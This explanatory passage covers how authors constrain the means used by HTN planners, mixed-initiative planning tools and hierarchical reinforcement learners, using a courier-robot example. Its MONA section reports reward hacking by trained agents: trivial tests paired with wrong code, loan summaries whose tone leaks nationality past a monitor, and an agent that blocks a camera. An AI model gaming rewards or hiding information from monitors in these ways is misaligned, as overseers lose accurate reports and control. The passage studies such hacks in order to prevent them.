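### Incomplete traces, landmarks and human teachers

Recorded traces often have gaps. Zhuo and colleagues (2009, 2014) learn from traces in which some facts are missing from the states between the actions. Their 2014 learner finds the methods and the action descriptions together, and Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, report that this worked better than finding the methods first and the action descriptions afterwards. Gaps also matter for control, because the learner can't make the guard's agreement to a request a precondition if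 the traces never record whether the guard agreed.

Other learners need less from the author because they find the subtasks themselves by looking for landmarks. Xu and Muñoz-Avila describe the learner of Fine-Morris (2020), which receives actions and traces but no declared effects. It treats each trace as a text and each fact as a word, and uses a language-processing technique to group related facts into goals. Xu and Muñoz-Avila also describe CurricuLAMA (2024), which takes landmarks from classical planning problems and arranges them into exercises of increasing difficulty for HTN-MAKER.

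Landmarks are poorly suited to the courier's job. Every plan has to make "robot holds parcel", "robot in hall" and "robot in lab" true on the way to "parcel in lab". The signature and the open door aren't landmarks, because the card plan requires neither. A program that built a hierarchy from landmarks alone would therefore include getting from the hall into the lab as a subtask without specifying how to do it.

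A robot that works among people could learn from them directly. HDL's traces came from an expert, and a trainer who groups the steps of a demonstration into named tasks gives the learner more information than the sequence alone. Langley warns that people's demonstrations may have missing or extra steps, while most learners assume complete and correct ones. Conversation can fill some of the gaps, as in three systems that Xu and Muñoz-Avila list. ROSIE asks a human teacher to define concepts it doesn't know. VAL uses a language model to interpret a person's instructions and keeps asking about unknown actions until it has a hierarchy. STARS analyses and repairs several plans from a language model, then asks a person for a simple confirmation. In all three, a person can vouch for a step, such as the signature, that the lab requires for reasons missing from the planning model.

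### Asking a language model when no method applies

The planner ChatHTN uses a language model to decompose a task only when no existing method applies. It sends the model the current state, the available actions, and the task's declared preconditions and effects. The model returns a sequence of actions, which ChatHTN checks against the declared effects.

The original ChatHTN queried its language model again each time a similar task came up. Xu and Muñoz-Avila added a learner that turns each accepted answer into a method. It computes the method's preconditions by working backwards through the actions, as HTN-MAKER does, and replaces names with variables. Once the language model has worked out how a drone can rescue Maria, the planner can plan John's rescue without another query. A query takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

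The researchers wrote complete method libraries for a delivery domain and a search-and-rescue domain, then removed one method at a time and ran the planner three times on each of 10 random problems. The language model was GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. With the learner, the planner consistently needed fewer queries to the model, and it often solved more problems because each avoided query removed a chance of a wrong answer. The planner discarded its new methods after every problem, so the gain came entirely from tasks that recurred within a problem, as when there were five packages or five survivors.

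Both versions did badly when the method for the top-level task was missing. The language model then had to write the whole plan, and successful plans in the delivery domain had about 50 to 80 actions. The learned methods were also rigid because they could contain only a fixed list of actions. A method learned from a place with two survivors rescues exactly two, so the planner has to query the language model again when there are three.

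For the person writing the methods, the main change is what happens when none of them applies. Suppose the register method requires "guard at desk", and nobody is there. No method for be-admitted applies, so an ordinary HTN planner reports failure, but ChatHTN asks the language model. The sequence take-card, enter-with-card achieves "robot in lab" and passes the check. The learner then works backwards and stores a new method, which lets the robot take the card and go in whenever it is in the hall and the card is on the desk. The guard's absence isn't a precondition, because neither action depends on it, so the method also applies when the guard is at the desk.

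A language model might well avoid this answer because, unlike a classical planner, it has learned from ordinary language that people don't take a guard's key card without asking. But the experiments measured queries and solved problems, so they don't show how often such learned norms would protect the lab.

### Does the order of the lessons matter?

In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) start with no methods. Their new version of the planner accepts answers that mix actions with compound tasks, so it can learn a real hierarchy. They ask whether the planner should learn while solving the test problems or practise on prepared exercises first.

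Their program generates the exercises itself. It creates a tiny random problem, such as sending a package from a place in one city to a place in another, and prompts the language model for a plan and for the actions that belong to each task. It checks the plan by simulation, then turns each task into an exercise that starts from the state in which that task came up. In this example, the planner practises driving the package to the airport, flying it, and driving it to its destination before attempting the whole delivery.

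The researchers compared three configurations of the same planner.

| Configuration | Before the test | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic curriculum | The planner practises on exercises from the language model's checked plans | It reuses its methods and queries the model for the remaining gaps |
| Human-written curriculum | The planner practises on a small set of exercises that an expert chose | It needs no queries |
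| No curriculum | Nothing | It queries the model whenever it lacks a method, from the top task down |

The experiments used four domains. In Transportation, the planner delivers packages, and in SearchAndRescue it finds and rescues people. Factory comes from the 2020 planning competition. Mystery has the same logic as Transportation, with random words in place of the usual vocabulary. The exercises were far smaller than the test problems. A Transportation exercise had 54 facts on average, compared with 406 for a small test problem and 1,606 for a large one.

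Without a curriculum, the planner handled Transportation and SearchAndRescue but failed on the medium and large problems in Factory and Mystery, where it exceeded the 30-prompt limit. The researchers explain that the language model sometimes proposes steps that suit the current task but lead to a dead end much later. The planner can't identify which decision was wrong, so it backtracks one step at a time and sends more queries.

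They describe Factory and Mystery as the complex domains, but Mystery is no more complex than Transportation, and the test problems in those two have the same average numbers of facts. The planner's failure in Mystery therefore suggests that the language model relied on familiar words such as "truck" and "airport" when it decomposed the delivery tasks. This is a reason to be cautious in a workplace with its own vocabulary, but also a reason to hope that a model would avoid the guard's card because of what the words mean.

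The savings in tokens, the units of text that language-model providers charge for, were mixed. In the two easier domains, the automatic curriculum used more tokens in total than learning on the job, because the preparation used more than it saved. In Factory and Mystery, it used about as many tokens or fewer on the small problems. The paper's abstract claims that automatic curricula substantially reduce token use, which fits the harder domains better than the easier ones.

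The human-written curriculum did best. After practising on it, the planner had every method it needed and sent no queries in any domain at any problem size. The researchers treat it as an upper limit for automatic curricula and say that writing it took extensive expertise and effort. The expert controlled which skills the planner acquired by writing exercises that each paired a starting state with a task. How the planner accomplished each task still depended on the language model's proposals and the declared effects.

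### Where does a person still have a say?

People make several decisions in these systems, and each can protect part of the courier's procedure.

| What a person decides | What this can achieve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks exist | The robot can't receive an order for a task that has no name | How the robot does the named tasks |
| The declared effects | With "card on desk" among the effects of deliver, no plan may end with the card missing | Borrowing the card and putting it back |
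| The examples | HTN-MAKER never learns to take the card if no trace contains that action | Required steps that the learner drops, such as the signature |
| Which learned methods to keep | A reviewer can reject a method that uses the card | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

A person controls the examples only if a person supplies them. In both of Xu and Muñoz-Avila's systems, a language model supplies the decompositions, so the human author is responsible only for the tasks, the effects and the review.

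Review is the only one of the four that deals with the steps directly, and it gets harder as a library grows. The hand-written delivery library in the 2025 experiments had eight methods, while HTN-MAKER kept an average of 42 for a similar domain even after pruning. The comparison is rough because the hand-written library split the job into more tasks. A reviewer will probably notice take-card in a list of steps more easily than a missing signature. Comparing each learned method with the trace it came from would help, since it would show every step the learner dropped.

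Neither Hogg nor Xu and Muñoz-Avila had anyone approve the learned methods before the planner used them. Their results show how many problems the methods solve and what resources they require, but not how many unacceptable methods a reviewer would catch or how long the review would take. The experiment in which programmers misread a very small library for a robot arm, even with extra help, gives some reason to doubt that reviewers would catch most of them.

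A plan verifier could do part of the reviewer's work. The author could keep a list of forbidden plans, starting with the five-action card plan, and use the verifier after every round of learning to check whether the new methods could produce any of them. The methods that HTN-MAKER and the 2025 learner produce have totally ordered subtasks, which makes verification easier. The check would catch only the plans on the list, so the author would again have to anticipate the shortcuts.

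## How can a person choose the decomposition during planning?

A human operator who works with the planner can steer the plan for one job without changing the method library. Researchers call this mixed-initiative planning because the planner and the operator take turns refining the same plan. The operator sees the job at hand, whereas someone who reviews the library has to imagine every state in which the planner might use it. In *Domain Metatheories*, Myers (2000) gives two reasons people want to plan this way. Many believe that planning a complex operation takes human creativity and experience. Even with a complete library, people often want to take part so that they understand the plan and how it came about.

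### Steering the courier

Suppose the courier robot has a working badge. The badge method and the register method are separate, and the register method now requires the fact "guard at desk". The lab also has an east and a west door, and be-admitted takes the door as a parameter. Without human intervention, a planner that tries the badge method first returns the five-action badge plan through the east door. A human operator could intervene in several ways.

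| What the operator does | Steps for be-admitted | Do the methods allow the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| picks the register method | sign, ask, wait, enter | yes |
| forbids the badge method | sign, ask, wait, enter | yes |
| fixes the door as the west one | swipe, enter by the west door | yes |
| asks for alternatives | both versions, to choose from | yes |
| adds sign-register to the badge plan | sign, swipe, enter | no, the badge method has no signature |
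| sets aside "guard at desk" while the guard is away | sign, ask, wait, enter | no, the register method doesn't apply |

Forbidding one method has the same result as picking the other here only because be-admitted has two methods. If the author added a third, for robots with an escort, an operator who forbade the badge method would leave the planner to choose between the other two.

The last two rows differ from the rest because the author ruled out the resulting plans. An operator may have a good reason for either request. One who adds the signature wants to be stricter than the author, and one who sets aside the precondition may be able to see the guard walking back to the desk. But an operator who is allowed to add any step can also add take-card.

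### Advice in the operator's own terms

To pick a method by name, the operator has to know the library. *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers, 1996) proposes a formal language for telling an HTN planner, at a higher level, how to go about a job. The advice applies to one planning session and doesn't change the methods.

A person can give the planner role advice, which governs the objects a plan uses, or method advice, which governs the approach. "Stay in 3-star ensuite hotels while vacationing in Scotland" is role advice, and "Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart" is method advice. Each piece of advice names something to use or avoid and the kind of task it applies to. The planner can interpret the advice because the methods' author has labelled them with features, such as air, land or water travel, and their variables with roles, such as carrier or destination.

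The courier's author could label the register method "leaves a record". While auditors are in the building, the operator could then advise the planner to use only admission methods with that label, without knowing how many there are. Myers's algorithm is sound and complete, so every plan it returns follows the advice, and it finds such a plan if one exists.

If the guard is away, no plan follows this advice, so strict enforcement returns nothing. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) describes two other responses. Soft enforcement prefers choices that fit the advice but disregards advice that causes a conflict, so the robot would use its badge and leave no record. The other searches for a subset of the advice that the planner can satisfy. An operator who means the advice as an order needs strict enforcement, but one expressing a wish would probably rather have a plan.

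The labels are extra work for the author. Myers argues that mistakes in them matter less than mistakes in the methods, since labels don't change which plans are legal. That is true for the library, but less so for an operator who uses advice to forbid something. If the operator forbids "unrecorded entry" and the author forgot to put that label on a new method, the planner may still use the method.

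Labels also help when an operator asks for alternatives. A planner that chooses at random can produce ten plans that differ only in which of two identical trucks carries a parcel. Myers and a colleague instead rank the labels by criteria such as comfort and affordability. Hotels rank above motels and campsites for comfort but below them for affordability. To get two different plans, their program steers the planner towards comfort for one and affordability for the other. It only changes the order in which the planner considers its choices, so every legal plan stays available. Myers reports experiments in which this reliably produced meaningfully different plans. The experiments did not test whether people chose better with these plans.

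For the courier, the author could rank the badge method higher for speed and the register method higher for traceability, and the operator would see one plan of each kind. As of 2000, Myers had only proposed automatic summaries, such as a line stating that one plan uses hotels and the other camping.

### How four systems divide the decisions

Most HTN planners of the 1980s ran with little supervision, but some designers intended theirs to be interactive. Georgievski and Aiello date SIPE, the "System for Interactive Planning and Execution", to 1984 and its successor SIPE-2 to 1990. O-Plan, from Austin Tate's group in Edinburgh, belongs to the same generation.

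*Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* (Tate, 1994) describes the operator and the system as working on a shared set of partial plans, which each narrows by adding constraints. The software's design puts neither in charge, but whoever sets up O-Plan can give either side more authority. At one extreme, the operator breaks down the tasks and the system fills in the details. At the other, the system plans automatically. With the courier, the operator might choose how the robot gets in while the planner works out the rest.

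*HICAP* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 1999) describes a system that helps military commanders and their staff plan evacuations of civilians. Military doctrine sets the upper levels of the task hierarchy, and a task editor keeps an agenda of the tasks that doctrine requires the staff to address. The staff choose a task and refine it in a dialogue with a second program, which offers decompositions from earlier operations. An officer can therefore choose how to carry out a required task. As with methods learned from plan traces, a decomposition that someone used once in an emergency can look like an ordinary option.

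PASSAT goes furthest in letting the operator depart from what the author wrote. Myers, Tyson and colleagues (2002), in *PASSAT*, present it as a tool for writing plans, with a library of templates that record standard operating procedures and earlier cases. In *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003), the motivating example is planning special-forces missions, where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge in advance. The templates are HTN methods, but PASSAT treats them as guidelines. When a compound task comes up, the user can

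- apply a template, or let the planner do so automatically;
- write a new list of subtasks;
- sketch part of a solution and ask PASSAT to complete it;
- drop the task.

The user can also give a variable a value that violates a constraint, or tell PASSAT to disregard a constraint that doesn't hold. Myers and colleagues give three reasons for doing this: the user has newer information, the constraint is too strict for the situation, or the user wants to explore what would happen.

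A sketch is an incomplete list of tasks, either actions or compound tasks, that the finished plan should contain. If the courier's operator sketches sign-register, PASSAT would complete the sketch with the register method. If the operator sketches sign-register and swipe-badge together, no method contains both. Earlier sketching software assumed that every sketch had a valid completion. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) dropped that assumption in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*. When a sketch has no valid completion, PASSAT identifies the problem and suggests repairs, and the user chooses among them.

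The evidence that these systems help people is thin. The 2003 description of PASSAT is a demonstration and reports no test with users. *Using Guidelines To Constrain Interactive Case-Based Htn Planning* reports an experiment in which HICAP's plans did better than those from alternative approaches in a highly detailed military simulator. A simulator can show how an evacuation turns out, but not whether tired staff would notice that a suggested decomposition doesn't suit the situation. The call for a 2005 ICAPS workshop on mixed-initiative planning still listed gaining user acceptance and assessing the effect on planning performance among the challenges.

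### Does a changed plan still have to follow the methods?

PASSAT lets the user depart from the templates. Behnke and colleagues argue in *Change the Plan* that the planner should instead check every edited plan against the methods. An HTN problem usually has no goal formula, so if an edited plan only had to be executable, any executable sequence would count as a solution. An operator could then edit the courier's plan so that the robot drives to the hall and stops, and the planner would accept it.

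The one relaxation they allow is that a plan may contain more ordering constraints than its methods imposed. Without this, a planner could show two steps in no particular order and then not let the user put one of them first, which they expect would be extremely confusing.

This rule makes ordinary requests hard to answer. The researchers took a list of requests drawn from experience with MAPGEN, a planning system for the Mars rovers, and worked out how hard each would be to answer in HTN planning.

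| Request | Classical planning | HTN planning |
|---|---|---|
| Put this step before that one and change nothing else | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Add, remove or replace one action | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find any plan with one given action before another | PSPACE-complete | semi-decidable |

A scientist might ask to replace an ordinary photograph with an infrared one, or to remove a drive that would cover a rock sample in dust. A classical planner makes the change and runs the new plan in the model. An HTN planner also has to check whether its methods could have produced that plan.

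The proof for adding an action shows that answering the request is at least as hard as verifying a plan, which is NP-complete. It starts with any method library and any sequence of actions to verify, then adds a new top task with two methods. The first method consists of exactly that sequence, so the sequence is a plan for the new task. The second consists of the library's old top task and a new action, beep, which has no preconditions or effects and appears nowhere else. If an operator then asks to add a beep to the sequence, only the second method can supply it, so the request can be met only if the old methods could have produced the sequence.

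Ordering is difficult for a different reason. A partially ordered plan counts as a solution if at least one order of its steps is executable. A new constraint may rule out the order that worked, and the planner then has to search for another. The problem would be solvable in polynomial time if every order had to be executable.

Operators can also ask for bigger changes. If the planner may make up to $k$ edits to satisfy an ordering request, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, but the difficulty comes mainly from large values of $k$. Behnke and colleagues think ten or fewer edits might be enough in practice, and a small limit also keeps the plan recognisable. Completing a sketch is only semi-decidable. If no task can reappear in its own decomposition, the problem is decidable but still NEXPTIME-complete.

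Their proof for sketches also provides a method for completing them. Each task in the sketch gets a new fact that becomes true when the plan includes the task, and a final technical step requires all those facts to be true. Any HTN planner can then complete the sketch without new software. To their knowledge, no HTN system in 2016 could handle requests to change a finished plan, though systems for classical planning already could.

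An author can avoid much of this computation by writing totally ordered methods. Verification then takes polynomial time once a program has filled in the variables, and a new action can go in only a few places. In the courier's five-action badge plan, sign-register could go in six positions. The planner can check all six and will reject them because the badge method has no signature. It can immediately refuse the change and show the operator that the register method includes one.

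If the operator insists, someone could change the library to make the requested plan valid. Lin and Bercher (2021), in *Change the World*, study how hard it is to decide whether such a change exists, since a plan a user wants may reveal something missing from the model. Here the change would be a third method for be-admitted, with the steps sign-register, swipe-badge and enter-open-door. Unlike an override, this change would apply to every later delivery, so it should go through the library's author.

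### What the operator doesn't know

In PASSAT, the user may drop a task. Suppose an operator in a hurry looks for steps to cut from the courier's register plan. Dropping ask-guard leaves wait-for-guard without the fact it needs, so a program that checks preconditions can flag the problem, but dropping sign-register breaks no precondition, so the operator gets no warning.

Steps that are in a plan only because the author put them there are the hardest to protect from an operator's edits. An author could write the reason for such a step next to it, or make the signature a precondition of ask-guard so that dropping the signature causes a visible conflict. The system could also let the author mark steps that no one else may remove.

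An operator who may drop any task and add any action can turn the plan into any sequence, much as the careless do-anything task would. The methods then restrict only what the planner proposes. This is less dangerous than do-anything in one respect, since a person has to choose each departure from the methods, whereas a planner with do-anything searches for shortcuts every time. A lab could record these departures by running the plan verifier on the edited plan and listing every step and precondition that doesn't match the methods, and who changed it.

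Such a list protects the lab only if someone reads it, and the operator is already busy. A PASSAT user works through an agenda of tasks to expand, variables to fill in and constraints to resolve, which can get long in a large operation. *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring* describes two ways of ranking these decisions. The first puts the decisions that settle many later ones at the top. For the courier, that would be the choice of method for be-admitted, since the badge method makes every question about the guard irrelevant. The second follows the order in which people made the decisions in earlier planning sessions, which is convenient but also reproduces their habits, including any tendency to leave an awkward constraint until there is no time to consider it.

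People under this kind of load may approve whatever appears on the screen. None of the systems above came with a measurement of how often that happens. Some participants in the home-theatre experiment were certain about a setup with missing cables, even though they had only one job to check and no deadline.

### Approving a decomposition from a language model

When no method applies, ChatHTN asks a language model for help. After the model's answer passes the automatic check on effects, the planner could show it to a human operator before using it. The operator could then refuse a proposal such as take-card and enter-with-card, which the check allows.

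A person can easily judge a two-step proposal, but approval gets much harder when the language model has to plan the whole job. A missing signature would be hard to spot in the long delivery plans from Xu and Muñoz-Avila's experiments. Smaller proposals are easier to check but more numerous, and without a curriculum their planner would have needed dozens of approvals for some of the harder problems. Asking for approval only when a proposal contains an action from a short list, such as anything involving keys, would reduce the number of approvals, though the author would have to think of the right actions beforehand.

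A planner that learns from the model's answers also changes what the approval means. An operator might reasonably allow the robot to take the card once, on a night when the guard is away and a sample will spoil. The learner would then store a method that also applies when the guard is at the desk, so the operator's exception would become a permanent rule. A system that asks for approval and learns should therefore ask for separate approval of tonight's plan and the new method, and show the method's preconditions with the second request. The operator should decide on the plan, but the author should decide on the method unless the operator also knows why the lab has a register.

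## Can an authored hierarchy constrain reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. It learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state.

The agent discovers the effects of its actions by trial, so nobody has to describe them, but it learns which means are acceptable only through the reward. Suppose the courier robot earns 20 points for dropping the parcel in the lab and loses a point for each one-minute action. The register plan earns 13 points and the plan with the guard's card earns 15, so a robot that learns from this reward alone will end up taking the card. The author could add a penalty, but the robot has to take the card to find out about it. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*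 cites the standard guarantee for Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. The guarantee holds only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

### A program with gaps

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, let a person write part of the agent's behaviour in advance. The author builds a hierarchy of abstract machines, which are small programs made of four kinds of step. A machine can perform an action, call another machine as a subroutine, stop and return to its caller, or choose among several next steps. The choice steps are the only places where the learner has a decision to make. For the courier, the partial program might look like this:

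```
deliver:
    pick-up
    choose: walk through the yard, or walk along the corridor
    call be-admitted
    drop

be-admitted:
    if the robot has a badge: swipe-badge
    otherwise: sign-register, ask-guard, wait-for-guard
    enter-open-door
```

The route is a choice point, but signing the register isn't. Checking for a badge isn't a choice point either, because the program reads the answer from the current state. The program doesn't include taking the card, so the robot never does it, even while exploring.

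Suppose the corridor always takes three minutes. The yard takes one minute, or five if a truck is in the way, which happens on a quarter of deliveries. After pick-up, a robot without a badge can expect 12 points by the corridor and 13 by the yard, so it learns to use the yard. If trucks blocked the yard on three quarters of deliveries, the robot could expect 11 points by the yard and would learn to use the corridor. The author doesn't need to know how often the trucks come. Without the program, the robot could earn two more points by taking the card.

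An HTN planner would use its model to choose the route before the robot moves, whereas the learner chooses by trying both routes, which lets it cope with actions that sometimes go wrong.

### Why the learner can ignore everything else

Parr and Russell analyse such a program by combining it with the environment. Each state of the combined problem records both the state of the world and the position in the program. At most positions the program allows only one next step, so there is nothing to decide. They prove that those states can be removed, leaving a smaller decision problem whose states are just the choice points. The best policy for the smaller problem is also the best policy for the original problem among those the program allows.

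The agent can learn in the smaller problem without constructing it. Let $c$ be the last choice point, $a$ the option the agent took there, and $c'$ the next choice point. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(c,a)$ of the reward that will follow and corrects it whenever it reaches a new choice point:

$$Q(c,a) \leftarrow Q(c,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \beta_c V(c') - Q(c,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward collected since $c$, $V(c')$ is the estimated value of the best option at $c'$, and $\beta_c$ discounts that value for the time that has passed. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If every delivery starts from the same situation, the courier has only two numbers to learn. With the yard estimated at 13 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, a delivery that meets a truck earns 10 points from the choice point on, which lowers the estimate to 12.7.

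Parr and Russell tested the idea on a maze with about 3,600 states, in which each move went sideways by accident 20% of the time. In their three-level program, the top level picked a direction at each intersection, the middle picked one of four strategies for getting around an obstacle, and the bottom carried out the strategy.

| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a policy from a known model | 4,544 seconds | 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the smaller problem |
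| Learning steps to reach the same performance | 9,000,000 | 270,000 |

The first row compares finding the best policy overall with finding a good one, so the two tasks aren't quite equivalent. In the second row, plain Q-learning hadn't matched the constrained learner's best result after 20 million steps. Both results come from a single maze, and the people who wrote the program also designed the test. Parr and Russell attribute the speed to the knowledge in the program.

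The speed and the control come from the same restriction, but neither is guaranteed. The language allows anything from a complete solution to no constraint at all, so a careless author could write the equivalent of the do-anything task. Machines also aren't allowed to call each other in a circle, so their memory is fixed and they can't enforce the receptionist's rule that arrivals and departures must balance however many visitors come.

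Later work made the programs easier to write. Andre and Russell, in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added subroutines with parameters, memory variables, and interrupts that suspend one activity for another. An interrupt could send the courier to its charger halfway down the corridor. Their next language, ALisp, is essentially Lisp with choice points added. The documentation of *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, a code repository for ALisp, describes the learner's task as finding the best "completion" of a partial program. In deep hierarchies, one machine often calls another before anything in the world has changed. Bai and Russell (2017), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*, propose an algorithm that discovers these internal steps automatically.

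### Naming the subtask but not the steps

Dietterich's MAXQ requires less from the author, because the learner works out the steps within each subtask. The author specifies when each subtask ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each possible ending is.

His example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four places. The taxi loses a point for each action and gains 20 for a delivery. The author defines four subtasks: the whole job, getting the passenger, putting the passenger down, and navigating to a given place. While navigating, the taxi may only move, so it can't drop the passenger halfway. Getting the passenger and putting them down both use the navigation subtask, so the taxi has to learn it only once.

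MAXQ also splits the value of a state into contributions from each level of the hierarchy. Suppose the passenger is one square away and the destination is seven moves beyond that. The state's value is then 10, the sum of −1 for the next move, 0 for finishing the navigation, −1 for picking the passenger up, and 12 for finishing the whole job.

MAXQ gives an author less control over means than an abstract machine does. The courier's author could stop the robot from taking the card by leaving take-card off the list for be-admitted. Requiring the signature is harder, because a MAXQ subtask specifies how things should end. If the ending must include the robot's name in the register, the robot has to sign only on the first delivery, since its name is already there on later ones. The declared effects that HTN-MAKER learns from have the same problem.

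MAXQ has an optional feature, which Dietterich calls non-hierarchical execution, that weakens the hierarchy further. Normally a subtask runs until it ends. With this feature on, the agent reconsiders the whole hierarchy before every action and may abandon a subtask midway. This often earns more reward, and Dietterich found the extra learning it requires worthwhile in many problems. A lab that wants the robot to finish any admission procedure it starts should leave the feature off.

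### When does the constraint cost reward?

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of its own subtasks, without regard to the parent task.

His example is a robot that has to get from a left room to a goal in a right room and loses one point per move. The wall between the rooms has two doors. The goal is two moves from the spot just beyond the upper door and six from the spot just beyond the lower door. The author defines one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal, and gives both exits the same value.

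Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. In the subtask for leaving the room, it takes the lower door because that door is nearer, and it loses eight points over the whole trip. Going through the upper door would lose only six. The hierarchy permits the better route, since it requires only that the robot leave the room and then reach the goal. The robot misses that route because it learned to leave the room without considering what happens next.

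The author can fix this by valuing the exits at −2 and −6, but that requires knowing the answer in advance. Mistakes in these definitions can cause worse problems than a detour. If the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right room counts leaving the room as success, then from most squares the robot ends up moving back and forth between the rooms forever.

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because a subtask learned without regard to its context is easy to reuse and can ignore irrelevant facts, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is driving to the pickup. *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) showed that ALisp programs can ignore many irrelevant facts and still reach hierarchical optimality. On two variants of the taxi problem, this led to faster learning and better policies.

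The courier also loses two points per delivery to its hierarchy, compared with the card plan. A better learning algorithm can't recover them, because every policy that fits the program includes the signature and the guard. The author wants that loss, but the detour through the lower door benefits nobody. A low score doesn't show which kind of loss has occurred, so an author should check whether the program or the learner is responsible before loosening any constraints.

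### Approving each step instead of listing the steps

A partial program needs an author who can outline the work. That is realistic for a delivery but much less so for an agent that writes software, where acceptable ways of working are too varied to list. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that tries to control how an agent pursues its goals without such a list.

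They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and they focus on hacks that take several steps, none of which is enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds these hacks because it credits an early step with the rewards that come later. If the courier takes the card and the parcel then arrives, some of the 20 points count in favour of taking the card.

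MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training considers only the step at hand and ignores all later rewards. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each step is likely to be for the rest of the job. The agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. An overseer who knows the lab's rules would approve of signing the register and disapprove of taking the card. The parcel's eventual arrival couldn't change either judgement.

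Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments.

| Environment | What ordinary reinforcement learning produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then code that has to pass them | Trivial tests, and wrong code that passes them | More varied tests, and code that does better on separate, high-quality tests |
| A language model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Summaries whose tone reveals the nationality | Neutral summaries and decisions that don't depend on nationality |
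| An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocks the camera with one box and pushes in both | The agent pushes in one box |

In the first environment, a separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this by writing the same test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged.

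In the loan environment, the researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The best possible score without using nationality was 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary agent beat that score while almost never triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationality in otherwise identical applications. The MONA agent scored about as well as the finances allow, and the swap made no difference.

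Within each of the two language-model environments, both agents received the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step counted towards the first. So nobody had to approve of varied tests or neutral summaries, or recognise the hack. The agent had no reason to write easy tests because it gained nothing from them when it wrote them. This is strong evidence that short-sighted training removes the incentive to hack in these settings, but weaker evidence about approval itself, which covered only narrow points such as whether the tests were correct.

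### What does it cost, and where should approval come from?

The MONA agents earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agents, which is almost inevitable because they don't optimise the total. In the programming and grid environments, they did better by the standard the designers cared about. The more serious drawback would arise where the measured reward is accurate. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. An agent trained with MONA can surpass its overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as an expert whose expected results define the approval. But it is unlikely to learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of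 early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

The benefit also depends on how the overseer judges each step. In one variant of the loan experiment, the overseer judged a summary by letting a fixed copy of the model decide the loan and checking the result. The agent learned to steer that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the courier example, the overseer would be simulating the rest of the delivery and approving take-card because the parcel arrives quickly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers predict whether a step will help without observing what the agent does next.

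Overseers can't judge every training step by hand, so a practical system would need a learned substitute for their judgment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested one in the camera environment. Two simple models estimated how likely a step was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval.

| | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
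|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. The third comes from a pilot of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that the zero in that row is poor evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment does not show whether a learned overseer can be informative enough to teach the job without rewarding the hack.

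### Two ways to control the means

The difference between the two approaches matters most for steps that nobody anticipated.

| | Partial program | Approval during training |
|---|---|---|
| When people judge the means | Before learning starts | When the agent proposes a step |
| The lab installs a doorbell for couriers | The robot can't use it until someone edits the program | The overseer can approve it the first time the robot tries it |
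| The robot discovers that it can slip in behind a member of staff | It can't do so unless a choice point allows it | It learns to, if the overseer sees only a quicker way in |
| The signature, which doesn't help the delivery | The robot always signs | The robot learns to sign only if the overseer values the rule |
| After training | The program still restricts every action | Nothing checks the actions unless someone adds a separate control |

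Approval suits work that is too varied to write down, while a partial program suits rules that must hold every time. The lab could combine them by fixing the admission procedure in a program and using approval to train the choices the program leaves open, though none of these experiments tested this.

### What stays out of reach

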